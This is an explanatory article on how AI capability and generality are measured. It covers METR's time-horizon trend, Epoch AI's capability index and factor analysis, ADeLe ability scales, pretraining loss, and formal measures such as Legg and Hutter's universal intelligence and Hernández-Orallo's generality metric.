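METR also treats its human times as if they were exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) drops that assumption. Accounting for people who tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the times were all wrong in the same direction by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, so a 40-hour horizon could be 17 hours or 92. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that affects all models equally shifts the whole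 line without changing its slope. The trend is therefore more trustworthy than any single horizon, unless the errors are larger for long tasks than for short ones.

A steady doubling of the time horizon doesn't mean steady progress in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

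### What a longer horizon shows about breadth

METR's chart is well known outside its field. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to the way people share it, often with the suggestion that AI will soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks within a small group of technical fields. A system that could do a month of programming and nothing else would have a very long time horizon despite being narrow. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean that AI could automate every job.

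The professionals METR times have no prior context for each task. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers, because an employee who already knows the project might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner. The tasks have complete instructions and answers that a program can check. In METR's original research, agents did worse on messier tasks.

Automatic scoring also makes the results look better. In 2025 METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from open-source software projects. Its code passed the automatic tests 38% of the time, but METR found none of it good enough to add to the projects unchanged, because of missing tests, poor documentation or untidy code.

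Laboratories can also train models on tasks that are scored automatically. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives a reward for success, works best where a computer can check the answer, as it can in coding and mathematics but not in choosing a promising research question. Rapid growth on METR's original tasks could therefore partly reflect how well those tasks suit the training method. METR (2026) allowed for this when it called Claude Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". It based that judgment mainly on one task, a contest to train a small language model quickly, and on information from Anthropic.

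Kinniment and colleagues added some tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on test design, while every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who with colleagues has described a growing gap between AI's performance on checkable and open-ended work, welcomed the new tasks but said much more work was needed. There are too few of these tasks to give a doubling time.

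Companies' own staff get worse results from AI than METR's chart might suggest. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, draws on data about AI use inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the time horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating from METR's data for comparable models gives horizons of roughly nine and six hours, which are 33 and 41 times longer.

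The 33-fold gap comes from comparing real jobs with an extrapolation, and the companies didn't choose their tasks the way METR does. Staff who see a model improve may also start giving it harder assignments, which would hold down its measured horizon. Even so, the resulting error would have to be enormous to account for the whole gap. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted.

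Growth in horizons in fields that have little to do with software is a better test of breadth. METR has found similar exponential trends in other domains, but from very different starting points, and expects horizons across all valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. In its 2025 comparison, agents that operated a computer by looking at the screen had horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks, though they were improving at a similar rate. Tesla's driving software improved much more slowly, with its horizon doubling about every 20 months.

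These rates matter more than the starting points. If horizons in some field are 64 times shorter than in software, that field is six doublings behind. At 3.6 months per doubling, it would reach software's present level in under two years, but at 20 months per doubling it would take ten. Parallel growth in unrelated fields would be good evidence that models are becoming more general, since improving only coding tools would have little effect on other fields. But METR's comparison used mostly existing benchmarks with answers that a computer can check. Nobody has measured a comparable trend in nursing, negotiating a contract or running a project for a year, and a test of a year-long project would need a year to record how long the first person took.

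## Combining many benchmarks into one capability score

Tests of paid work cover a limited range of jobs, and no benchmark stays useful for long. Once the leading models all score near the maximum, the benchmark can no longer distinguish between them, which researchers call saturation. A model from 2023 and one from 2026 may therefore have no informative test in common, because the older model fails the hard tests and the newer one passes the easy ones.

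Epoch AI deals with this by combining scores from 41 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index is based on the assumption that a single underlying quantity, called a capability factor, makes a model good or bad at many tests. If such a factor exists, a rising index might mean that AI is becoming more general. But the index would also rise if developers were improving many unrelated skills at the same time.

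### How the index works

The ECI uses item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. It gives each model an ability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. A logistic curve then gives the expected score:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

Suppose a model has an ability of 150 and takes three benchmarks, each with a slope of 0.1.

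| Benchmark difficulty | Slope × (ability − difficulty) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 2 | 88% |
| 150 | 0 | 50% |
| 170 | −2 | 12% |

With a slope of 0.2, the expected scores would be 98%, 50% and 2%. A benchmark with a steep slope separates models of similar ability well, but it saturates sooner. METR's curve for task length has the same form, but uses the logarithm of time in place of ability and difficulty.

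Overlapping tests put models on one scale even if the models didn't all take the same easy or hard tests. Suppose an old model scores 88% on an easy benchmark and 27% on a medium one, both with a slope of 0.1. The formula then places the model 20 points above the easy benchmark and 10 points below the medium one, so the medium one is 30 points harder. A new model that skips the easy benchmark and scores 88% on the medium one is 20 points above the medium benchmark, and therefore 30 points above the old model. In practice, Epoch AI doesn't know the slopes in advance, so it looks for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit all the scores.

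This procedure needs an arbitrary zero and unit. Epoch AI fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, whereas an earlier version of the index gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7. Because the zero is arbitrary, it is meaningless to call a model that scores 150 "50% more capable" than one that scores 100.

Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results for each model and refits the whole index when new results arrive, so a model's score can change even if nobody has retested it. One Epoch AI dataset lists Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0 and another lists it at 153.1. Some benchmark results come from developers, who may publish only the favorable ones, so Epoch AI also runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards.

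### Current scores and trend

The table gives scores from Epoch AI's data as of early September 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | Fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Fixed |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 156.1–161.2 |
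| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

Claude Fable 5 held the record, but GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were all within 1.5 points of it. The intervals are about six points wide, so the order of these four is uncertain.

The best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this feature improved by 6 points a year. According to Epoch AI, growth in the best score sped up by 90% in April 2024. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. At that ratio, 14 points a year corresponds to a doubling about every four months, which is close to METR's latest estimate.

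The index penalises narrowness to some extent. DeepSeek Coder 33B, a model built for programming, has an ECI of 95.6, about the same as LLaMA-7B, a much smaller general model. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models can score low despite being very capable in their own field. It also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a general score of 155 and a mathematics score of 160 does as well on mathematics tests as a typical model with a general score of 160, so it must be weaker than that model in other subjects.

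### Evidence for a single capability factor

Combining benchmarks makes sense only if models that do well on one tend to do well on the others. Epoch AI tested this with rank correlations, which measure how similarly two benchmarks rank the same models. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. For example, if the best of five models on one benchmark came third on another, and the other four stayed in the same order, the correlation would be 0.7.

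Across 17 benchmarks, the median correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. Epoch AI also sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other". The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different ones. Models that do well on coding tests therefore usually do well on mathematics tests too.

Some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common. About 12% of the time, two unrelated tests would rank five models at least as similarly as in the example above. Luck is unlikely to explain a median correlation of 0.73 across more than 100 pairs, but any single correlation could be badly wrong.

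Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for the common factor more directly. This technique finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. It then finds a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most remaining variation, and so on.

The first component captured about half of the variation. All of its weights were positive, and the largest were between 0.19 and 0.30, although the benchmarks included doctoral-level science questions, programming exercises and video games. A model that scores highly on this component is good at most of the tests, which is why the paper's title calls it "general capability".

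The second component was only slightly larger than random data would produce. Models scored highly on it if they were good at working as agents, for example by doing office tasks, operating a computer or building factories in the game *Factorio*, but poor at understanding video and at very hard mathematics. A colleague recognised this combination as typical of Anthropic's Claude. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. The component, nicknamed "Claudiness", probably reflects Anthropic's choice to concentrate on coding agents.

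Most models have been tested on only some of the benchmarks, so Epoch AI estimated many of the scores in this analysis from the nearest matches in the data. This may have made the common factor look stronger than it is, because the estimates follow patterns already in the data.

### From one factor to general intelligence

The g factor typically accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation in people's scores on a set of mental tests. This is close to the figure for AI models, but there are several reasons not to conclude that the models have general intelligence.

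One is that psychologists usually compare people of about the same age. If they tested children aged 4 to 16 together, vocabulary and running speed would be strongly correlated, because older children are better at both. The AI data have this problem. METR's results, for example, run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and the newer model would score higher on almost any test.

Release dates alone could produce correlations as high as Epoch AI's. Suppose release date accounts for 75% of the variation in each of two benchmark scores, and the remaining variation in one is unrelated to the remaining variation in the other. The correlation between the scores will be 0.75, even though among models released in the same month, a model's score on one benchmark doesn't help predict its score on the other. Epoch AI acknowledges that a wide range of dates inflates the correlations. Fiction.liveBench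 only has results for models released since December 2024, so its ranking of models can more easily differ from other benchmarks' rankings. High correlations among models released a few weeks apart would be much better evidence of a common ability.

Scores may also rise together because developers work on everything at once. Epoch AI's analysis of "Claudiness" contrasts two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers have to work on each one. Every score still rises because customers want models that can do many things, so companies pay for all of that work.

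AI has at times resembled each of these worlds. DeepMind's AlphaGo was superhuman at Go but could do nothing else. A few years later, language models trained only to predict text from the web beat specialised programs at many language tasks, as one would expect in the deep world. Benchmark scores look much the same in either world. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on coding agents didn't make Claude exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence, though training on one industry's tasks might also help with others.

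An unusual benchmark could help settle the question. If models had never seen anything like it in training and their scores still followed the general factor, the deep world would become more likely. But outsiders don't know what the models were trained on. Tests that leading models fail also get the most attention, so the unusual benchmarks people hear about may be unrepresentative.

The difference affects forecasts as well as definitions. In the deep world, progress on tasks that developers can easily train for should carry over to other tasks. In the contingent world, models could still become very broad, but only while companies could afford to train them on one task after another.

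Factor analysis also fails to detect abilities that don't vary between models. The ADeLe Team, which developed a rival method, points out that an ability can't explain why some models score higher than others if nearly every model has it or nearly every model lacks it. Suppose no current model could learn a job over several months as an employee does. The first component could still account for half or even all of the variation in scores, and the analysis would not reveal that this ability was missing.

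The number of factors also varies with the analysis and the models studied. Burnell and colleagues found three factors in 2023 (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while another analysis that year found one. Epoch AI later found one strong factor and one weak one. The ADeLe Team attributes these differences to changes in the models and a narrow selection of benchmarks, noting that Epoch AI's component analysis used mostly reasoning and mathematics tests. The team also argues that describing models as having one to three abilities is inconsistent with calling their performance jagged. This last criticism is too strong, because performance can still be quite uneven when one factor captures half of the variation.

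The strong correlations are still good evidence that language models aren't narrow in the way Stockfish and AlphaFold are. A collection of programs like those wouldn't produce correlations like these, since each program would do superbly on one test and fail the rest. But the correlations do little to show whether a broad ability is improving or developers are adding skills one at a time, because they are almost equally likely in either case.

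### Whether every point is the same size

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026) disagrees, arguing in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that benchmark scores can show which of two models is better, but not by how much. Temperature in Celsius, by contrast, is what statisticians call an interval scale, because the step from 10°C to 20°C is the same amount of heating as the step from 20°C to 30°C. Without such a scale for capability, it is hard to say whether progress is speeding up.

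The distances on the ECI depend partly on the choice of curve. With the logistic curve, scores of 12%, 50% and 88% are equally far apart. Another standard curve, the complementary log-log, makes the step from 12% to 50% about 1.5 times as large as the step from 50% to 88%. Lewis reports that other curves can fit benchmark data just as well, so the data don't determine which distances are right.

The choice of curve has little effect on the overall results. The ECI correlates at about 0.97 with the models' simple rank order, and Lewis concedes that other curves would mostly change the fine detail.

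Changes in the benchmarks are a more serious problem. Designers write new tests to separate the models that people currently care about. Suppose AI improves at a constant rate but each new benchmark is more sensitive to small differences in ability. Scores will climb faster on the new tests, and an analyst has to decide whether the models are improving faster or the tests have become more sensitive. Item response theory can separate the two, but only by assuming that the curve relating ability to score has the same basic shape for every benchmark, shifted or stretched.

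Lewis finds some signs that this has happened. On average, benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. Many of the new tests cover mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suit reasoning models. Adding them may have tilted the index towards those models' strengths, which would exaggerate the acceleration of 2024.

Epoch AI found faster progress on three of four measures, including the ECI and METR's time horizon. Lewis argues that the time horizon may have the same flaw, because METR combined very short tasks with longer ones that separate models more sharply. WeirdML, a single benchmark with a fairly shallow slope, showed no acceleration. This fits Lewis's explanation, but Lewis accepts that it isn't proof. Reasoning models may simply have improved faster and become better at the kinds of work that the new tests cover.

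Researchers could make the units more meaningful by using only benchmarks with equal slopes. If every benchmark had a slope of 0.1, an extra 10 points of ability would multiply the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7 on all of them. With unequal slopes, the same 10 points might multiply the odds by 2.7 on one benchmark and 7.4 on another. But equal slopes would only make the units consistent for answering test questions, and Lewis doubts that they would also be consistent for ability at mathematics or programming.

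Education researchers have a similar problem when they link tests for different school years to track children's progress. The same children's learning can seem to speed up or slow down with age, depending on the method. These researchers often have hundreds of questions and thousands of pupils, while the ECI relies on about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, with many results missing. The ECI is a reasonable guide to which models are better and to the broad direction of progress, but claims that depend on one ten-point gain being equal to another need other evidence.

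### Measuring several abilities

A single scale also fails when models and people find different things hard. Most people do very well on abstract puzzles such as those in ARC-AGI, but do little better than guessing on doctoral-level science questions. Many models have shown the opposite pattern. No single scale can fit both, because the puzzles would have to be easier than the science questions for people and harder for models.

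A version of the index with four abilities allows for this, with separate scales for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long agentic tasks, and older question-answering tests. It also scores groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. In late August 2026, the best models scored higher than every human group on science and about the same as skilled generalists on agentic tasks. On abstract puzzles, they probably scored higher than average adults but lower than experts.

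These results depend on sparse data, since only 6% of possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark had a score. Without extra assumptions, such as experts being at least as good as generalists at everything, repeated runs of the calculation gave conflicting answers. Even with such assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, and in those four, average adults still ranked above the best models on abstract puzzles.

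*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou et al., Nature, 2026) defines the abilities in advance instead of inferring them from scores. Its system, ADeLe, has 18 scales, covering things like attention, reasoning and knowledge of particular sciences. A written guide for each scale describes what a task at each level demands. For example, a question that needs a lot of chemistry but hardly any reasoning would have a high level for chemistry knowledge and a low level for reasoning.

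They then work out how often a model succeeds at each level of each demand, which gives a profile of its abilities. To predict whether the model will answer a new question correctly, they compare its profile with the question's demands. Adding or removing other models doesn't change the levels, so a score on these scales, unlike an ECI score, keeps its meaning as the technology improves.

The ADeLe Team measured how well this worked for 15 language models by the probability that a question the model got right had received a higher predicted chance of success than one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction would score 1. The average was about 0.82 for new questions from kinds of task already in the data, and about 0.80 for questions from other kinds of task. The small drop suggests that the profiles capture something common to different tasks, which makes them more useful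 for judging breadth than an average benchmark score.

The same method can check what a benchmark measures. The team compared the abilities 14 benchmarks were supposed to test with the abilities their questions demanded. The highest validity score was 40%, and nine benchmarks scored 0%. This is also a problem for correlations between categories, because a "reasoning" test and a "mathematics" test may be much more or much less alike than their names suggest.

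ADeLe's weakness is that its creators chose the 18 abilities and may have missed an important one. They reply that the initial choice matters less than whether the scales predict results, since researchers can add or drop scales based on how well they predict. The published results cover models only up to OpenAI's o1, from 2024, and the team says newer models and agents need a new version of ADeLe.

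### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, also reduces a model's ability to one number, but it measures how badly the model predicts text before later training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. The model reads part of a text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The developer takes the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and averages over the whole text:

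loss = average of −ln(probability of the correct token)

If a model gives the correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the negative natural logs are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the loss is their average, 0.77. Raising e to the power of the loss gives a perplexity of about 2.2. On average, the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice between 2.2 equally likely tokens.

OpenAI's chief scientist argues for this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). On this view, most methods for building AI products draw on intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a huge body of text, which is one simple process. Better prediction should therefore make many abilities possible at once. Unlike benchmarks, loss also needs no exam questions and can't saturate at 100%.

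OpenAI published its record of model losses in November 2026. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. This means perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70.

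Progress has recently been much faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to METR's plot of the OpenAI data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

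The sudden fall may have causes other than a lasting acceleration. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI spent two years failing to scale up its pretraining, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then benefited from the research and computing power it had accumulated in the meantime. If so, much of the fall was one company catching up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI used a small amount of text and that models may not be comparable if they divide text into tokens differently.

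Loss also misses a large part of what makes models useful. OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, as Mowshowitz observes, yet Epoch AI's index rose from 126 to 153. The improvement came mostly from later training, especially reinforcement learning. Kaplan makes the same objection on behalf of Anthropic, using a capability index called AECI whose values differ somewhat from the ECI's. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports these examples:

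| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss when predicting text, but o3 scored 22 points higher on capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four models but scored 12 points below o3, so ranking these models by loss does not rank them by capability.

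*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) estimates how much progress is not reflected in loss. It predicts the ECI of 19 open-weight reasoning models from their loss and release dates. Among models with the same loss, ECI rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so roughly half of their progress would not have shown up in loss. Closed models from the leading laboratories may follow a different pattern.

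A low loss is also weak evidence of breadth unless the text is varied. OpenAI measured loss on its own computer code, and Ord objected that recent models have had more training on code. A model trained only to write programs might do very well on such a measure. Ivanov calculated loss separately on code, web pages and a mixture of other text, and found that the three were strongly correlated, which is some reassurance about OpenAI's choice of text. But all 19 models were general language models, so the result doesn't show whether the correlation would hold for a specialised model, which might predict code well and a page of history badly.

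## Formal measures that separate breadth from skill

A single number such as Epoch AI's index or pretraining loss can improve because a model does new kinds of tasks or because it does familiar ones better. Some researchers have tried to avoid this ambiguity by starting from a mathematical definition of generality.

### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg, who suggested the term AGI, and Marcus Hutter define intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment can be any game, puzzle or job in which an agent acts, observes what happens and receives rewards. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best strategy is to guess one head every time. If the coins are heavily biased, a good player will notice and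 guess differently.

An agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward in every possible environment, weighted and added up:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent, which can be a program, an animal or a person |
| μ | One environment |
| E | All the environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1 |
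| V(π, μ) | The total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1 |
| K(μ) | The length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, known as its Kolmogorov complexity |
| Υ(π) | The agent's universal intelligence |

Each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight. Suppose there were only four environments, with shortest descriptions of 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits. Their weights would be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. An agent that earned the full reward in the first environment and nothing in the others would score 0.5, and so would an agent that earned half the reward in all four. The score therefore increases with breadth but doesn't measure it separately from skill.

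Narrow systems still score badly when the sum covers every environment. Deep Blue earns a high reward at chess, but chess has a tiny weight, and Deep Blue earns little elsewhere. Legg and Hutter argue that it would score lower than a very simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, because that program can exploit easy patterns in a great many environments.

The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Almost everyone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Giving simpler environments more weight rewards agents that say 10. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason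 for the weights.

This choice of weights heavily favors simple environments. An environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe, about as much as 125 characters of text, gets 1/2^990 the weight of one that takes 10 bits. Almost any paid job would need a far longer description, so an agent could be useless at all of them with almost no effect on its score.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because nobody can calculate K in general. To prove that a program is the shortest, a researcher would have to rule out every shorter one. Some of those run forever, and no method can identify all the programs that do. A researcher who finds a short description of an environment therefore can't always be sure it is the shortest.

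K also depends on the programming language, which Legg and Hutter formalise as a "reference machine". In the four-environment example, the first environment's description might take 3 bits on another machine, and the description of one of the others might take 1 bit. The specialist's score would then fall from 0.5 to 0.125, while the agent that earned half the reward everywhere would still score 0.5.

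Any two reference machines can simulate each other, which limits how far their weights can differ, but the limit is loose. If the program that translates between them is 100 bits long, a weight can change by a factor of up to 2^100, or about 10^30. *Universal Intelligence* acknowledges that a new machine can change the order of agents, but predicts that the effect on highly intelligent agents will be small if the machines are simple. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that without some such restriction, any computable agent, however useless, scores close to the maximum on some reference machine.

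Practical tests can only approximate the formula. Legg and Hutter suggested generating random programs, treating each as an environment, and averaging the agent's results. Legg and Veness (2011) developed a test of this kind in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed the Anytime Intelligence Test in 2010. It starts with very simple environments, then moves to more complex ones when the agent does well and simpler ones when the agent does badly. The examiner can stop at any time and use the score so far, although a longer test gives a better estimate. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also replaced K with a measure of complexity that is computable because it takes running time into account.

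### Capability and spread

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, give skill and breadth separate values. They plot the share of tasks an agent solves at each level of difficulty. Capability is the area under this curve, and generality is high if the agent solves nearly everything up to some difficulty and nearly nothing beyond it:

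spread = √(2 × moment − capability²)

generality = 1 ÷ spread

The moment is the area under a second curve, which plots the success rate at each difficulty multiplied by that difficulty. If two agents have equal capability, the one that fails more easy tasks and solves more hard ones has a larger moment, and therefore a larger spread.

| Agent | Capability | Moment | Spread | Normalised generality |
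|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none beyond | 5 | 12.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Solves half the tasks at every difficulty up to 10 | 5 | 25 | 5 | 0 |
| Solves every task from difficulty 5 to 10 and none below | 5 | 37.5 | 7.1 | −1 |

The second agent's capability is 0.5 × 10 = 5 and its moment is 0.5 × 10² ÷ 2 = 25, so its spread is √(50 − 25) = 5. The normalised score in the last column runs from −1 to 1 and can be compared across tests with different difficulty scales.

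An agent can be fully general and still weak. For example, an agent that solved every task up to difficulty 1 and none beyond would have a spread of zero, making it fully general, but a capability of only 1. AGI in the usual sense would need both high capability and high generality.

The success curve doesn't show why an agent fails easy tasks. The second agent in the table might be a specialist that has mastered half the subjects and knows nothing about the rest, or an erratic generalist with an even chance of solving any task. An examiner could tell them apart by repeating the tasks, since the specialist would succeed and fail on the same ones each time.

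METR's curve for task length is a success curve of this kind, with difficulty measured as the logarithm of human working time. GPT-5's curve implies a spread of a little over three doublings of task length. Since the 50% and 80% horizons grow at similar rates, the curve's slope and spread have stayed about the same. By this measure, longer horizons reflect rising capability with little change in generality. However, errors in the human times also flatten the curve, so the true spread may be smaller.

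Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied their measure to people, animals and machines. The table gives six of their 13 analyses. A positive correlation means that more capable individuals or systems tended to be more general.

| Test | Who or what took it | Average normalised generality | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze puzzles | 496 people | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Continuing a series of letters | 48 people and 12 programs | 0.41 | 0.32 |
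| Recognising distorted pictures | People, macaques and neural networks | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Remembering smells | 10 rats | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Classifying irises, first difficulty scale | 419 programs | 0.75 | −0.32 |
| Classifying irises, second difficulty scale | The same programs | 0.84 | 0.11 |

The letter series show most clearly why the distinction is useful. Two programs that looked for arithmetic progressions had high capability but were less general than most of the people. They solved difficult series that fitted their method but failed simple ones that didn't, a pattern that an average score would have hidden.

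Across the 13 analyses, generality rarely fell as capability rose, so skill didn't seem to require specialisation. The strongest correlation between the two, for distorted pictures, is the least reliable. The pictures covered a small range of difficulty, and Hernández-Orallo and colleagues warn that the experiment's design may have produced the correlation.

This approach has an advantage over the item response theory behind Epoch AI's index because an agent's generality doesn't depend on which other agents took the test, as long as the difficulty scale is based on the tasks themselves. But someone has to choose that scale, and the choice affects the results. For the irises, the first scale counted how many of the ten most similar flowers belonged to another species, and the second counted the steps a decision tree needed to classify the flower. With the same programs and flowers, switching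 scales changed the most general program from a kind of decision tree to a support vector machine, a quite different method, and reversed the sign of the correlation between capability and generality.

Generality also depends on the choice of tasks, and a high score is evidence about AGI only if the tasks are varied enough. If every task is a chess game, with difficulty measured by the opponent's strength, a program that beats everyone up to a certain strength and loses to everyone stronger counts as perfectly general, even if it can do nothing else. On a benchmark of abstract learning problems, simple learning programs had about the same capability as people and were more general, though they couldn't do an assistant's job.

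### Readiness against generality

A technology can mature without becoming broader. *AI Watch* (Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo, 2020), a report for the European Commission, shows this by plotting how ready a technology is against how general it is. It measures readiness on a nine-point scale introduced by NASA. At level 1, researchers have observed the basic principles, level 3 is an experimental proof of concept, and level 9 is a system that works in real use. The ratings describe the best system any team or company has produced.

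Home cleaning robots had a steep drop in readiness.

| Level of generality | Example | Readiness in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| One cleaning task, without handling varied objects | Vacuuming a floor | 9 |
| One task that requires handling varied objects | Folding laundry | 3 |
| Many household chores by the same robot | General cleaning | 1 |

This table would not change if sales of robot vacuum cleaners rose tenfold, or if companies perfected separate robots for windows, swimming pools and lawns, even though together those robots would cover many more chores. Progress towards breadth would appear as a rise in the second or third row. In 2020, manufacturers were adding voice assistants and video calls to their vacuum cleaners instead of the ability to pick things up, so the products were improving without moving towards general cleaning.

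Virtual assistants have since changed in the other way. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues rated three levels of virtual assistant. Those that answered set questions on one subject got 9, and those that took spoken questions on many subjects got 7 to 9. The third level, assistants that would discuss any topic and anticipate the user's needs, got 1 to 3. Two years later, ChatGPT could discuss almost anything, though it did little anticipating. Much of the third level had gone from early research to a mass-market product, which the spread of narrow products can't easily explain.

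The charts are less useful for forecasting. The first edition suggests that a steep drop in readiness often means fundamental research is still needed, but open-ended conversation arrived quickly. It did note that heavy investment might soon raise assistants' readiness at the third level. The second edition, by Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues (2022), came out in the same year as ChatGPT and still found high readiness only for narrow technologies.

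The reports' authors assigned the ratings by judgment, and a panel of specialists then reviewed them. The shape of a chart also depends on how its scale divides generality into levels. Adding a level for robots that handle a few familiar objects would turn one steep drop into two gentler ones. Some scales also mix breadth with other qualities. The lower levels for machine translation mostly describe how much human help the software needs, and a program could need less help without covering any new kind of text.

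Levels aren't comparable between technologies, either. A robot at the top of the cleaning scale might be unable to hold a conversation, and would still be narrow by any usual definition of AGI.

Using readiness as a target can also lead researchers to sacrifice generality. European research programmes often ask applicants to reach a particular readiness level. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues warn that this can encourage researchers to reach that level by solving a simplified version of a problem in one carefully chosen setting. The solution may not work anywhere else.

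### Whether generality is relative

Choosing a reference machine, a difficulty scale or a set of levels means deciding which tasks matter and how much. Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI grid does not specify the list of tasks, and Chollet's measure of how efficiently a system acquires skills also depends on the range of tasks. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that this dependence is unavoidable and that calling a system AGI without specifying the tasks has no definite meaning.

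Majumdar defines AGI only relative to a set of tasks, the probability of encountering each one, a scoring rule and a budget for resources such as computing and time. To qualify, an agent must satisfy nine conditions, including learning new tasks, transferring what it has learned and combining skills. The breadth condition requires it to succeed on a randomly drawn task with at least a stated probability, such as 95%.

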